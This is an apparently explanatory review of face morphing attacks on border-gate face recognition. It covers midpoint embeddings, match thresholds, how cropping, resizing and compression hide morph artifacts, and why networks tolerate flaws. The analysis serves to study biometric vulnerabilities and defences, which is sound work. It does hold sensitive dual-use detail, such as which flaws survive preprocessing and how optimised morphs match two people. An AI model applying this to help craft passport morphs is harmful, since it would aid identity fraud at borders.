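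The scores in this example are invented, and how they compare with the threshold depends on the network. ArcFace is a training method, and networks trained with it can have quite different thresholds. For a false match rate of one in 10,000, *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.356, while *Breaking High Confidence* has 0.253. In *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks*, Kessler, Raja and colleagues (2023) tested another ArcFace implementation on other photos and got 0.502 for a rate of 0.1%, which they report as a distance of 0.498. At that threshold, a score of 0.54 passes narrowly and 0.49 fails, so a criminal would want an accomplice with a similar face.

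### Can a real image get there?

The midpoint is an embedding, which is a list of numbers, but a passport office requires a photo. It was not obvious that any image would produce that embedding, let alone one that looks like a face.

Kelly and colleagues tried to find such images for MobileFaceNet, a small recognition network whose embeddings have 128 numbers. They trained a second network, a decoder, to turn embeddings back into pictures. An embedding should not record background or expression, so a third network supplied those details from one contributor's photo. They trained the decoder to produce a picture that resembled that photo pixel by pixel and whose embedding was close to the midpoint between the two contributors' embeddings. The resulting image looks like one contributor to a person, but its embedding lies between those of the two contributors.

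They tested 506 pairs of photos of similar-looking people who were not in the training set, and set each threshold to keep the false match rate below 0.1%. MobileFaceNet matched all of the decoder's images to both contributors, compared with 97.3% of landmark-based morphs. The match rate understates the difference because it cannot exceed 100%. The angles were very close to the theoretical limit, and optimising each image further brought them closer.

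Networks that were not used to optimise the images were harder to fool. ArcFace matched 61.1% of the optimised images to both contributors, and VGG16, an older network, matched 43.1%. Both networks matched more of the ordinary landmark-based morphs, at 85.4% and 63.0% respectively. Each network arranges faces differently, so an image at the midpoint for one network may be far from the midpoint for another.

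In the follow-up, *Worst-Case Morphs using Wasserstein ALI and Improved MIPGAN*, Kelly, Nauta and colleagues (2023) tried to close this gap. They built a new portrait generator, WALI, and made closeness to the midpoint one of its training goals. They then optimised each image against one or two recognition networks, and did the same with MIPGAN, an existing morphing method with a stronger generator.

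The table gives the morph match rates when MobileFaceNet and ElasticFace guided the optimisation. The limit is the rate the midpoints themselves would achieve, and the last column is the share of genuine comparisons each network wrongly rejects at the same threshold.

| Network | Landmark-based | WALI | Improved MIPGAN | Limit | Genuine rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet (guide) | 65.7% | 96.6% | 91.8% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
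| ElasticFace (guide) | 56.9% | 81.8% | 83.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| CurricularFace | 45.9% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| ArcFace | 70.7% | 76.2% | 84.5% | 97.9% | 0.2% |
| FaceNet | 36.8% | 47.2% | 51.1% | 71.8% | 3.4% |
| PocketNet | 34.1% | 49.3% | 49.0% | 84.2% | 3.8% |
| VGG16 | 36.4% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 92.0% | 7.6% |
| Dlib | 45.1% | 32.6% | 42.4% | 72.3% | 5.8% |

The limit can be below 100% because a new probe is some distance from its owner's source photo, which also reduced the value in the worked example from 0.74 to 0.54. Real images came within a percentage point of the limit on MobileFaceNet. On the six networks not used to guide the optimisation, improved MIPGAN reached between 46% and 86% of the limit, and it beat landmark-based morphs on all but Dlib.

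The choice of guide network made a large difference. With MobileFaceNet as the only guide, CurricularFace matched just 8.6% of the WALI morphs. Adding ElasticFace as a second guide raised this to 46.6%, even though CurricularFace was not used as a guide. Presumably ElasticFace and CurricularFace, the two newer networks, arrange faces in similar ways.

The rates in the two papers are not comparable. Landmark-based morphs scored 97.3% on MobileFaceNet in the first and 65.7% in the second, although the photo collection and number of pairs were the same.

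The WALI morphs were small and blurry, with artifacts around the mouth and eyes, and Kelly and colleagues expect that a border guard would probably notice them. Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) decode the midpoint directly in *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*, and the more effective version of their method also produces visible flaws.

Landmark-based morphs seem to fall in the same region, although they aren't designed to hit the midpoint. Kessler and colleagues plotted the scores of such morphs and found that they lay between the scores for genuine pairs and those for different people, closer to the genuine pairs. *Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) bases a morph detector on the same pattern, in which a morph matches each contributor less well than an unmorphed photo of that person would.

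### What a stricter threshold costs

If morphs score lower than genuine photos, raising the threshold far enough would block them, but it would also reject some genuine pairs. *Breaking High Confidence* lets us estimate how many for its ArcFace network. The table shows how many genuine pairs the network still accepts in two standard tests, one of everyday photos and one of photos taken many years apart. The last column adds the hypothetical midpoint morph that scored 0.54.

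| False match rate | Threshold | Everyday photos accepted | Large age gaps accepted | Example morph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.198 | 99.70% | 97.50% | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.253 | 99.70% | 95.73% | Passes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.310 | 99.63% | 93.43% | Passes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.542 | 94.47% | 34.23% | Fails, just |

(The acceptance rates in the first row use thresholds fitted to each test, 0.189 and 0.181, which are slightly looser than the one shown.)

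The example morph still matches when the false match rate is set a hundred times stricter than usual. The setting that stops it rejects 5.5% of genuine everyday pairs, which is more than Frontex allows, and about two thirds of genuine pairs with large age gaps. Those age gaps are probably wider than the ten years a passport lasts, so the rejection rate at a real gate should fall between these two figures.

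The last threshold may be too high. Each earlier step raises the threshold by less than 0.06, but the final one raises it by 0.23. The estimate comes from random samples of 4,096 people, or about 8.4 million pairs, so at a false match rate of one in a million, only about eight pairs determine the threshold. A few people listed twice under different names would be enough to raise it. But any operator who sets the threshold at 0.542 will turn away those travellers, whatever the actual false match rate is.

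The downside of a stricter threshold also depends on the network. Kessler and colleagues set four networks to a false match rate of 0.1% and tested them on morphs from a landmark-based program. They paired people of the same sex and ethnicity and of similar age, either at random or by choosing lookalikes with a network called MagFace. The match rates below are approximate because they come from subtracting the share of genuine pairs rejected from a combined measure in the paper.

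| Network | Genuine pairs rejected | Morphs matched, random partners | Morphs matched, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.4% | 72% | 97% |
| ArcFace | 5.1% | 27% | 67% |
| VGG-Face | 31.8% | 10% | 26% |
| DeepFace | 78.4% | 1% | 3% |

The better a network is at matching two photos of the same person, the more morphs it accepts. Kessler and colleagues call this the morphing attack paradox. An accurate network scores nearly all genuine pairs well above the threshold, so a morph can score much lower than a genuine pair and still pass. A poor network lacks this margin, and DeepFace stopped almost all the morphs because it rejected almost everybody.

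Kelly and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2023, when the two of eight networks that rejected the fewest genuine pairs also had the highest limits. The pattern is not strict, since VGG16 rejected the most genuine pairs and still had a limit of 92%.

The paradox makes some low match rates look better than they are. Ferrara and colleagues tested 5,748 morphs on four freely available networks, with ten gate photos of each contributor. Only 1.3% of the morphs matched both contributors at least once on all four networks. But three of the networks rejected between 27.5% and 31.4% of genuine comparisons, so no border agency could have used them. The fourth, ArcFace, rejected 6.0%, still slightly more than Frontex allows. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the low morph match rates mainly to these rejections.

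MagFace is the only system for which a stricter threshold looks promising. Its scores for morphs and genuine pairs overlapped only slightly, and Kessler and colleagues think the change could make it much less vulnerable. For ArcFace and two commercial products, the overlap was too large for this to work. Even for MagFace, the test was fairly easy, because the photos were all taken between 2003 and 2007, too short a period for anyone to age by ten years, and the morphs had not been improved by hand.

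### What the score leaves out

The whole comparison at the gate comes down to one formula. With $f$ for the network, $I$ for the passport image and $P$ for the probe, the score is

$$\text{score}(I,P) = \frac{f(I)\cdot f(P)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert f(P)\rVert}$$

The score depends only on the two images' embeddings. No term in the formula measures whether $I$ looks like a photograph of a real person. The length of a MagFace embedding increases with image quality, but the formula divides by that length, which removes the quality information from the score.

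Many different images can have the same embedding. MobileFaceNet reduces 37,632 colour values to 128 numbers, so a clean portrait and a badly flawed one may have nearly the same embedding and therefore nearly the same score. A flaw lowers the score only if it moves the embedding away from the probe, and a large move may be needed to bring the score below the match threshold. Suppose a flaw pushes the midpoint morph from the worked example in a direction unrelated to the probe. The embedding would have to turn by about 68° before its score of 0.54 fell below the threshold of 0.198. At the stricter ArcFace threshold of 0.502, about 21° would be enough.

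## Which flaws disappear before the network sees the photo?

Many flaws can't lower the score because they never reach the network, which receives only a shrunken square of the passport photo.

### From a portrait to 112 by 112 pixels

A face detector processes the photo first. It returns a box around the face and, in most research systems, the positions of five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It does not check whether the face is genuine.

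The next program moves the face to a standard position. Hugging Face's *face align*, a copy of the alignment code that researchers commonly use with ArcFace, has a template with a target position for each landmark. The code finds the rotation, scaling and shift that bring the five landmarks as close as possible to their targets:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\ y'\end{pmatrix} = k\begin{pmatrix}\cos\phi & -\sin\phi\\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\ y\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}t_x\\ t_y\end{pmatrix}$$

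Here $(x, y)$ is a point in the photo, $(x', y')$ is its new position, $\phi$ is the angle of rotation, $k$ is the scale factor, and $t_x$ and $t_y$ are the horizontal and vertical shifts. The same $k$ applies in both directions, so alignment cannot stretch a face or correct a nose that is too wide for it.

The code keeps a 112-by-112-pixel square and discards everything outside it. In the template, the eyes are 35.2 pixels apart and about 52 pixels below the top edge. The corners of the mouth are 20 pixels above the bottom edge, so the square ends near the chin.

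AdaFace and ElasticFace take the same input size as ArcFace (Blasingame and Liu, 2024, *Greedy-DiM*), while Dlib's network takes 150 by 150 pixels (*Humans Vs. Algorithms*). The last step before the network is to scale the colour values, typically from a range of 0 to 255 to a range of −1 to 1. This scaling is reversible, so it removes no flaws.

Networks also learn from small images. *Lightweight Face Recognition Challenge* (2019) describes a competition whose 5.1 million training photos of 93,000 people were shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels. Based on an adult pupil distance of about 63 millimetres, each pixel covers nearly two millimetres of the face. A network trained on such images has little chance to learn what finer details should look like.

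### What shrinking does to a thin line

Take a passport photo in which the eyes are 120 pixels apart. (For their own tests, Seibold and colleagues accepted photos with at least 90.) The scale factor is

$$k = \frac{35.2}{120} \approx 0.29$$

so each pixel of the network's input replaces a patch of the photo 3.4 pixels wide and 3.4 pixels high. The iris shrinks from about 23 pixels across to fewer than seven. A ghost line two pixels wide now covers 0.6 of a pixel.

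The effect on that line depends on how the program calculates the new pixels. It can average all the pixels in each patch, which mixes the line with its surroundings and makes it fainter. Or it can read the photo only at points 3.4 pixels apart, mixing the four pixels nearest to each point and ignoring the rest. The table gives results for both methods, for flaws that differ from their surroundings by 40 of the 256 brightness levels and for grain with a typical strength of 10 levels. The lines are straight and vertical, and their figures are for the pixel where the line shows most strongly.

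| Flaw in the photo | Strength after averaging | Strength after reading single points |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 pixel wide | 6 to 12 | 0 to 40 |
| Line 2 pixels wide | 12 to 23 | 0 to 40 |
| Line 8 pixels wide | 40 | 40 |
| Seam with one side darker | 40 | 40 |
| Fine grain, random from pixel to pixel | 3 | 7 |

Without averaging, how well a thin line survives depends partly on where it happens to fall. The two-pixel line vanishes in 12% of possible positions, because it falls between two reading points, and keeps its full strength in 29%. A curved edge, such as a doubled iris, passes through all of these positions, so it comes out as a row of stronger and weaker dots. Engineers call such false patterns aliasing.

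Shrinking the photo softens a seam but doesn't remove it, because the area on one side is still 40 levels darker than the area on the other.

The ArcFace alignment code samples the photo at single points, using a function from OpenCV, a free image library, without blurring the photo first. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) compared several libraries by shrinking a picture of a circle to an eighth of its size. Pillow, another free library, averaged over a wider area to suit the reduction and produced a smooth circle. OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow didn't do this with their default settings, and produced jagged or broken circles.

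Such differences can affect a network's answer. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), Pillow resized an artificial test picture of 6 by 6 pixels to all black, while OpenCV resized it to all white, although both used the method that copies the nearest pixel. The differences on ordinary photos were much smaller, but they still made a trained network give wrong predictions.

The number of resizing steps also affects the result. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) shows that, with the usual methods, halving a picture twice does not generally give the same image as reducing it to a quarter at once. A passport photo is reduced at least twice, at the passport office and at the gate, so a laboratory that feeds large original morphs straight into a recognition system is testing slightly different images from the ones a gate would process. If the eyes in the original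 are 500 pixels apart, each pixel in the reduced image covers about 200 original pixels, and a program that doesn't average uses only four of them.

Shrinking probably hides blur better than any other artifact, because it removes fine detail from genuine photos as well. In *StableMorph*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) scored the sharpness of morphs and genuine portraits with standard quality software. In one photo collection, genuine portraits averaged 95.7, while morphs from two landmark-based programs averaged 19.7 and 39.8. Much of that difference between the full-size pictures should disappear once they are shrunk so far that a pixel covers two millimetres of skin.

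### Pictures that change when they shrink

In an image-scaling attack, someone builds a picture that looks like one thing at full size and another after resizing. Parmar and colleagues describe this as the worst case of shrinking an image without averaging its pixels. If the resizing program reads only a small share of the pixels, the attacker can hide a completely different picture in them, and a person looking at the full-size file mostly sees the pixels the program ignores.

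Averaging prevents this simple version, but two different pictures can still become identical. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) studies how AI models that process pictures and text prepare images. It presents pairs of visibly different pictures whose differences cancel out exactly when the program halves the images, even with proper averaging. This happens only under narrow conditions. None of the 200 benchmark photos had an original size that the program would reduce by a whole-number factor.

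Face alignment usually shrinks a photo by a non-integer factor such as 3.4 and often rotates it slightly. Printing and scanning would also replace every pixel value. An exact cancellation is unlikely to survive these changes, but an ordinary morph doesn't depend on one. Its thin lines fade for the same reason as the hidden differences, but by accident and less completely.

### What the crop removes

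The square in the worked example is 381 pixels wide in the original photo. It would cover about two thirds of a passport chip image, which is 413 by 531 pixels. If the eyes in that image were 90 pixels apart, the square would cover just over a third. It mainly leaves out the top of the hair, the neck and the clothes.

Landmark-based morphs often have ghosting there. Programs that blend only the face avoid it, but Kabbani and colleagues explain that these programs need the two faces to line up very closely and leave traces that forensic software can find.

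The next table applies the ArcFace template and the worked example to the common artifacts.

| Artifact | What reaches the network | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosting in clothes, shoulders and lower neck | Nothing | Outside the square |
| Ghosting in the hair | Part of it | The square takes in the hairline but not the crown |
| Ghosting at the ears and temples | Most of the larger shadows | The square is wider than the face |
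| Doubled edges at the iris and nostrils, double reflections | Faint or broken remains | About a pixel wide or less |
| Misshapen pupils | Very little | A pupil is only about two pixels across |
| Blur and missing skin texture | Little that differs from a genuine photo | Shrinking blurs genuine photos too |
| Fine grain | A weaker version | Depends on how much the program averages |
| Seam on the forehead, large colour blotches | Nearly all of it | Inside the square and many pixels long |
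| Nose or mouth with odd proportions | Nearly all of it | Alignment keeps proportions |

The forehead seam stays because the square reaches about nine centimetres above the eyes, higher than most people's hairline. *Impact of Image Context for Single Deep Learning Face Morphing Attack Detection* (Pimenta, Medvedev and Gonçalves, 2023) includes a version of the template with the eyes 10 pixels nearer the top. That would remove nearly two centimetres of forehead and hair, but the seam would usually still be inside the square.

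Crops vary much more than this between systems, and sometimes within one paper. In *Leveraging Diffusion For Strong and High Quality Face Morphing Attacks*, Blasingame and Liu (2023) tested three networks on portraits already framed like passport photos, so they skipped face detection. For FaceNet, they shrank the shorter side to 180 pixels and cut out a 160-pixel square. For a network called VGGFace2, they shrank it to 256 and cut out a 224-pixel square. For ArcFace, they shrank it to 112 and kept its full length.

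The same paper also measures the effect of the crop. The researchers ran a face detector that cuts tightly around the face, then added back a margin of up to 80 pixels before giving the image to FaceNet. This table shows the share of morph comparisons that FaceNet accepted at a false match rate of 0.1%. FRLL, FERET and FRGC are collections of face photos.

| Photos | Type of morph | No margin | 20 pixels | 40 pixels | 80 pixels |
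|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRLL | Landmark-based (OpenCV) | 76.2% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 48.4% |
| FRLL | Generated (diffusion) | 51.3% | 54.5% | 57.1% | 59.0% |
| FERET | Landmark-based (OpenCV) | 36.1% | 38.4% | 37.6% | 13.9% |
| FERET | Generated (diffusion) | 23.2% | 26.0% | 25.9% | 30.4% |
| FRGC | Landmark-based (OpenCV) | 17.0% | 18.5% | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| FRGC | Generated (diffusion) | 9.7% | 10.7% | 12.3% | 15.6% |

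Adding 40 pixels of margin made little difference to the landmark-based morphs, but with 80 pixels, FaceNet accepted a third to three fifths fewer of them than with no margin. Morphs from another landmark-based program showed the same pattern, whereas two other types of generated morph did better with a wider crop.

Blasingame and Liu conclude that cropping faces less tightly would make a recognition system more resistant to morphs with flaws outside the central face. This is the best evidence that tight cropping protects flawed morphs, but it doesn't prove that the flaws caused the drop. In the wider crop, the network also receives hair and background that may not match the probe, so a clean morph with somebody else's hair might show as large a drop.

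A wider margin presumably also made the face smaller in the network's input, so the test changed resolution and crop together. The generated morphs may have done better because having fewer pixels per face made people harder to tell apart. The paper does not give the share of genuine pairs that FaceNet accepted at each margin, which would help settle this.

Other networks can match morphs even with a wide crop. For the 2024 tests, Blasingame and Liu aligned every image in the style of FFHQ, a collection of portraits used to train image generators. That crop is roughly four times as wide as the distance between the eyes, compared with 3.2 times for the ArcFace template. ArcFace, AdaFace and ElasticFace still matched 92% to 94% of the OpenCV morphs to both contributors.

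The 2023 paper reports only 48% for ArcFace on OpenCV morphs from the same photo collection. The crop may explain some of the difference, but the contributors may too, because the 2024 tests used pairs chosen for their similarity. The two ArcFace networks were also trained on different photos.

Pimenta and colleagues studied how cropping affects morph detectors by training them on eleven crops, in which the face filled from 15% to 94% of the image. They recommend crops in which the face fills 51% to 62% of the image for an ordinary detector, and 42% to 77% for one that also learned to recognise people. At the usual ArcFace scale, the face filled 42%.

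Error rates vary erratically with the crop, although a medium one should work best, since a wide crop wastes pixels on the background and a tight one loses the edges where blending fails. In one test with about 2,000 morphs, the researchers set the second type of detector to miss 10% of morphs and measured the share of genuine photos it wrongly flagged. That share was 4.0% when the face took up 42% of the image, 16.2% at 51%, 3.4% at 62% and 16.8% at 70%. These swings look more like chance differences between training runs than effects of the crop.

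The detectors were also trained on blends of two photos of the same person, labelled as genuine, to make them respond to mixed identities instead of blending flaws. The experiment is therefore a weak guide to how much visible evidence each crop removes.

### Printing, scanning and compression

The passport office removes some of the photo's detail before the gate processes it. The image on the chip would take up about 660 kilobytes uncompressed, so it has to be compressed about 44-fold to fit into 15 kilobytes.

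Compression mostly discards fine detail, and genuine photos have more of it than morphs. The detector in *Humans Vs. Algorithms* that counts corners and edges uses this difference by counting them before and after compressing each photo. A genuine photo should lose more of them than a morph. The same loss makes genuine photos and morphs look more alike once both are stored on a chip. Seibold and colleagues cite earlier research in which compressed morphs were harder to detect.

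Printing and scanning harm matching much less, and barely changed the morph match rate in Ferrara and Franco's tests. Most of the detail lost is too fine for a network that works with pixels two millimetres wide to use.

Whether this loss of detail contributes to the gap between people and software depends on who examines the photo. The officer at the passport counter may examine the original print, which can show flaws that are missing from the scanned and compressed copy the gate receives. A border guard who opens the chip image has the same file as the gate, so only the crop and the final reduction in size can remove flaws the guard could see before the image reaches the network.

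### Are these the flaws that people notice?

Cropping the photo mostly removes artifacts that the successful viewers in *Humans Vs. Algorithms* seldom relied on. Shrinking it probably matters more, because it weakens the fine doubling in the eyes, and those viewers named the eyes more often than any other part of the face.

Morph detectors are further evidence that the crop is not the main explanation. In the same study, the neural network that classified all 15 photos correctly received only the area between the eyebrows and the mouth, and nothing beyond the outer corners of the eyes. This crop is much tighter than the one a recognition network gets and excludes the forehead seam. The five detectors that Seibold and colleagues tested also used only the inner face, with images of about passport-chip size. Four of the five had an equal error rate below 1% on ordinary morphs from the team's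 mixed collection.

Plenty of evidence therefore remains inside the crop before the final reduction, but it is less clear how much remains afterwards. The detector in *Humans Vs. Algorithms* received its small area at 224 by 224 pixels, from photos that were mostly several megapixels. Each pixel covered about 0.4 millimetres of the face, roughly a quarter of the width that an ArcFace pixel covers.

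A direct test would be to show people the 112 by 112 image that the network receives and ask whether it is a morph. If they did no better than chance, preprocessing would explain most of the gap for those morphs. None of these studies ran this test. They also didn't compare match rates after repairing only the flaws outside the crop, or after changing the resizing method but not the crop.

The forehead seam needs no such test because it lies inside the ArcFace crop, can run across about 60 of the 112 pixels and keeps its contrast when the image shrinks. If a morph with a clear seam still matches both contributors, the cause must be how the network processes the image.

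## Why does the network disregard flaws that stay in the picture?

A neural network can find the traces of morphing in a small part of the face if trained to look for them. In *Accurate and Robust Neural Networks for Security Related Applications*, Seibold, Samek and colleagues (2018) gave a morph detector only the region from the eyebrows to the mouth and between the outer edges of the eyes. The neural network in *Humans Vs. Algorithms* received the same crop.

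The team collected about 1,900 photos of different people and blended pairs of the same sex. They kept the photos used to make the test morphs out of the training set. Their program blended only the inner face and hid the join with the surrounding skin. They added four altered copies of every picture, two blurred and two noisy, so that the detector couldn't rely on the pixel statistics left by morphing. The detector reached an equal error rate of 3.1% with an input of 224 by 224 pixels.

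The researchers then tried morphs with only one eye, the nose or the mouth blended. The detector missed most of them. A second version, which first learned to identify the blended region, did far better, and its equal error rate on complete morphs was also slightly lower (2.8%).

| Blended region | Detected after ordinary training | Detected after training by region |
|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 25% | 86% |
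| Right eye | 21% | 93% |
| Nose | 14% | 90% |
| Mouth | 13% | 79% |

The first detector probably struggled partly because it had never received a mostly genuine picture. But the team also traced its decisions back to the pixels behind them. When only the nose was a blend, 47% of the evidence for "morph" came from the nose and 49% came from the two untouched eyes. Seibold and colleagues think the eyes are usually enough to tell a morph from a genuine photo, so the network could do well in ordinary training without learning much about what a blended nose looks like. Their paper opens with the remark that networks "tend to learn only what they need for a task".

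That remark applies even more strongly to recognition networks, whose task doesn't require finding flaws at all. The first detector's only task was to find morphs, and even it made little use of flaws it didn't need.

The detector receives finer detail than a recognition network, so the comparison between them is imperfect. Blurred copies, which made up a fifth of the test pictures, reduce this difference somewhat. On a photo framed like a passport portrait, the blur would spread each point over roughly a millimetre of the face. This softens detail at least as much as the averaging a program does when it shrinks a photo for a recognition network. Even if all of the detector's errors had been on blurred pictures, it would still have caught about 85% of the blurred morphs. However, blurring only weakens fine detail, while shrinking also discards most of the pixels, so the detector may have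 used faint traces that a recognition network never receives.

### What recognition training rewards

Recognition training moves each photo's embedding towards the centre for that person. Suppose the network responds to a photo with a part that represents the person, of length 1, and a part at right angles to it that represents blur, of length $\varepsilon$. The angle $\theta$ between the photo and the person's centre is then given by

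$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

If the response to blur is half as strong as the response to the person ($\varepsilon = 0.5$), the photo ends up 27° from its centre. Training can bring the photo closer only by making $\varepsilon$ smaller. Training therefore penalises the network for responding to blur or to anything else that varies between photos of one person.

Photos from the web can be noisy, badly lit or heavily compressed, and the people in them may wear sunglasses or have a hand in front of their chin. Some training methods deliberately add more damage. Kim, Jain and Liu randomly cropped, shrank and recoloured some training photos for AdaFace, their 2022 method.

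A scar is different because it appears in all of one person's photos and helps to tell that person from others, so training preserves the network's response to it. Training keeps whatever details help to predict the name on the photo, whether or not they are natural.

The network has thus learned in training to tolerate blur and grain in a morph. Ghost edges and seams are harder to explain, since few of the training photos can have contained any, but they probably resemble things that the photos did contain. At two millimetres per pixel, a doubled iris looks similar to a slightly blurred one, and a seam across the forehead looks much like the edge of a fringe, a hat or a shadow. A network that has learned to match people with and without a hat may disregard the seam as well. This explanation is a plausible inference from how training works, not a measurement on morphs.

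### Too much invariance

Researchers call a network invariant to a change if the change leaves its output the same. Some invariance is the whole point of recognition, because a system that rejected people for getting a haircut would be useless. It is also unavoidable. For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, the new embedding is approximately

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$$

where $J$ is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each input value on each output value. ArcFace takes in 37,632 colour values and puts out 512 numbers, so there are at least 37,120 independent ways to change the picture slightly with practically no effect on the embedding. The count doesn't reveal which changes these are, or whether a person would care about them.

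Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) that one picture can be changed to look like another without changing a classifier's output scores. They built image classifiers that lose no information, so the original picture can be reconstructed by running the network backwards from its output. Part of the output determined the class, and the rest had no effect on it. The researchers combined the class part from one picture with the remaining part from another, then ran the network backwards to produce an image. The image looked like the second picture but received exactly the same class scores as the first. This worked for handwritten digits and everyday photographs.

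They put much of the blame on the usual training formula, which stops rewarding a network for learning more once it can already predict the label. In one demonstration, they added to each picture of a digit a single pixel whose position indicated the digit. Networks trained on these pictures relied on the pixel and did badly when its position no longer indicated the digit. Seibold and colleagues' first detector relied on the eyes in a similar way.

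(The better-known weakness of neural networks is the opposite one, in which a change too small for people to notice alters the output a great deal. Adversarial morphs exploit it.)

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested how networks compare with people. The term "metamers" comes from colour science, where it refers to lights that look the same but contain different mixtures of wavelengths. To make a model metamer, the researchers started from noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a natural picture or sound. They then asked people to identify the metamer, which for pictures meant choosing among 16 categories.

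People could often recognise metamers made from the early layers. Those from the late layers frequently looked like noise or meaningless texture, although the network still assigned them to the right category. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, and these failures predicted human failures well. So much of each network's invariance was specific to that network rather than required by the task. Training the networks to resist small adversarial changes made their metamers more recognisable to people, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did.

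It is unclear how far this applies to faces, because neither study used a face recognition network, and classifying objects into a few categories requires less detail than telling thousands of people apart. The closest parallel with faces is the midpoint images that Kelly and colleagues decoded, which look like one contributor but match both. These images worked less well on other networks, as one would expect from Feather and colleagues' metamers.

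But somebody had to use the network to search for all of these images. They prove that a network can treat pictures as equivalent when people do not. A program makes a landmark-based morph without using the network, and nothing in either study implies that the morph's ghost edges lie in a direction the network disregards. The argument that they do rests on the training photos.

### No output for "not a real face"

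Even a network that responded strongly to a seam would have no output to flag it. During training, the ArcFace formula converts the angles into a share for each person in the training set, and the shares add up to 1. There is no share for "nobody", "two people at once" or "not a photograph". After training, all that remains is a function that turns any image of the right size, even one without a face, into 512 numbers.

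A picture of wallpaper is harmless because the face detector normally rejects it, and its embedding would rarely be close to a traveller's. A morph passes the detector because it contains a face, and its embedding is close to those of two travellers.

In *MorDeephy*, Medvedev, Shadmand and Gonçalves (2022) point out that a morph belongs to several identities, so it is unclear which name to give it when training a recognition network. They therefore trained two networks side by side. Both learn the same name for a genuine photo, but for a morph, each learns the name of a different contributor. Training also adjusts the two sets of features so that comparing them distinguishes morphs from genuine photos. The researchers had to change both the labels and the training formula before the features would carry information about authenticity.

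### The length that the score discards

The cosine score ignores the length of an embedding, although the length can indicate image quality. Kim, Jain and Liu found a correlation of about 0.5 between length and a separate measure of image quality, and AdaFace uses length during training as a rough sign of how good a photo is. It gives more weight to photos that are hard for the network to recognize when their embeddings are long, and less when they are short, because a very poor photo may contain too little of the person to learn from.

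Some software uses the length to rate photos. OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), the reference program for the international standard on face image quality, gets its overall score from a MagFace network. Christoph Busch's slides, *Face Image Quality and Demographic Variability* (2026), show four example photos that OFIQ rated 84, 61, 26 and 7.

A gate can't rely on such a score to catch flawed morphs. *ViT-FIQA* (2025) explains that face image quality means how useful a photo is for recognition, not how good it looks. If a ghost edge doesn't stop the network from matching the face, even a perfectly accurate quality score need not fall.

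The designers also had only one kind of error in mind. Wayman (2021) quotes a NIST concept paper in which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka say that quality values are most useful for predicting missed matches between photos of the same person. They thought false matches were harder to predict, because a high score between two people should come only from similarity between their faces. A morph is similar to both contributors, so by this reasoning it could correctly receive a good quality score.

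Some quality software measures particular defects. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025) tests whether programs can detect a turned head or an uneven background, among other things, and the standard also includes sharpness. As Kabbani and colleagues note, a passport office that uses such checks may therefore reject a blurry morph for poor quality without suspecting that it is a morph. The checks protect the office only against morphs with the defects they measure.

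### Do poor quality scores predict failed matches?

Quality scores don't reliably predict missed matches, which is what they are designed to do. Ngan (2021) gives the example of eight mediocre photos, each matched against a good portrait of the same person. Two photos had the same quality value, 48, but their match scores were 1.38 and 2.78. A photo with a quality value of 22 matched slightly better than one with 57. One reason is that a match score depends on both photos. Beveridge, Phillips and colleagues observe in *When High-Quality Face Images Match Poorly* that people usually treat quality as a property of a single image and assume that two good images will match.

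In 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released a study in which Yevgeniy Sirotin, Jerry Tipton and two colleagues tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognition systems. According to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*, the systems matched faces with very low OFIQ scores at high accuracy, and filtering photos by score did not substantially reduce errors. The study found that the score might still help choose the best of several photos. Singal (2026) reports in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that NIST and the UN refugee agency also found in tests that poor scores don't always predict failures.

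Busch rates OFIQ more favourably. In his slides, he describes it as the best performer in a NIST test that discards the worst-rated photos step by step and measures how fast the missed matches disappear.

The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, as another program's result helps to show. Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST* describes an August 2025 test in which removing the 5% of images that the company's program rated lowest cut the share of missed matches from 1% to 0.30%. If there were 10,000 images, 100 would fail to match at first. The program would discard 500, and about 29 of the remaining 9,500 would still fail. The discarded images would therefore include about 71 of the 100 failures, along with about 429 images that would have matched.

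Recognition networks now tolerate poor photos so well that even the worst 5% rarely fail to match. As a result, a leading quality score can find most of the failures, but about six in seven of the photos it flags as poor would have matched. These tests used genuine photos, not morphs, but they show that a photo can have a lot of visible damage and still match.

### Does the network register the flaws after all?

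The network may respond to flaws rather than having learned to disregard them, but the threshold may be so loose that a morph still passes with a lower score. The training statistics favour this explanation. After ArcFace training, the average photo was still 38.5° from the centre of its own person's photos, so the network's invariance to differences between photos of the same person is far from complete.

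The best measurements come from a study of image compression, *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes*. Andreas, Schlett and Busch (2026) wanted to store a face in a printed barcode for temporary travel documents without a chip. They cropped 2,638 frontal photos to 112 by 112 pixels and compressed each to at most 1,024 bytes, about a fifteenth of the space the benchmark for passport chips allows. The photos visibly lose skin texture and detail in the eyes, especially in the white next to the iris, where people also look for ghost edges in a morph.

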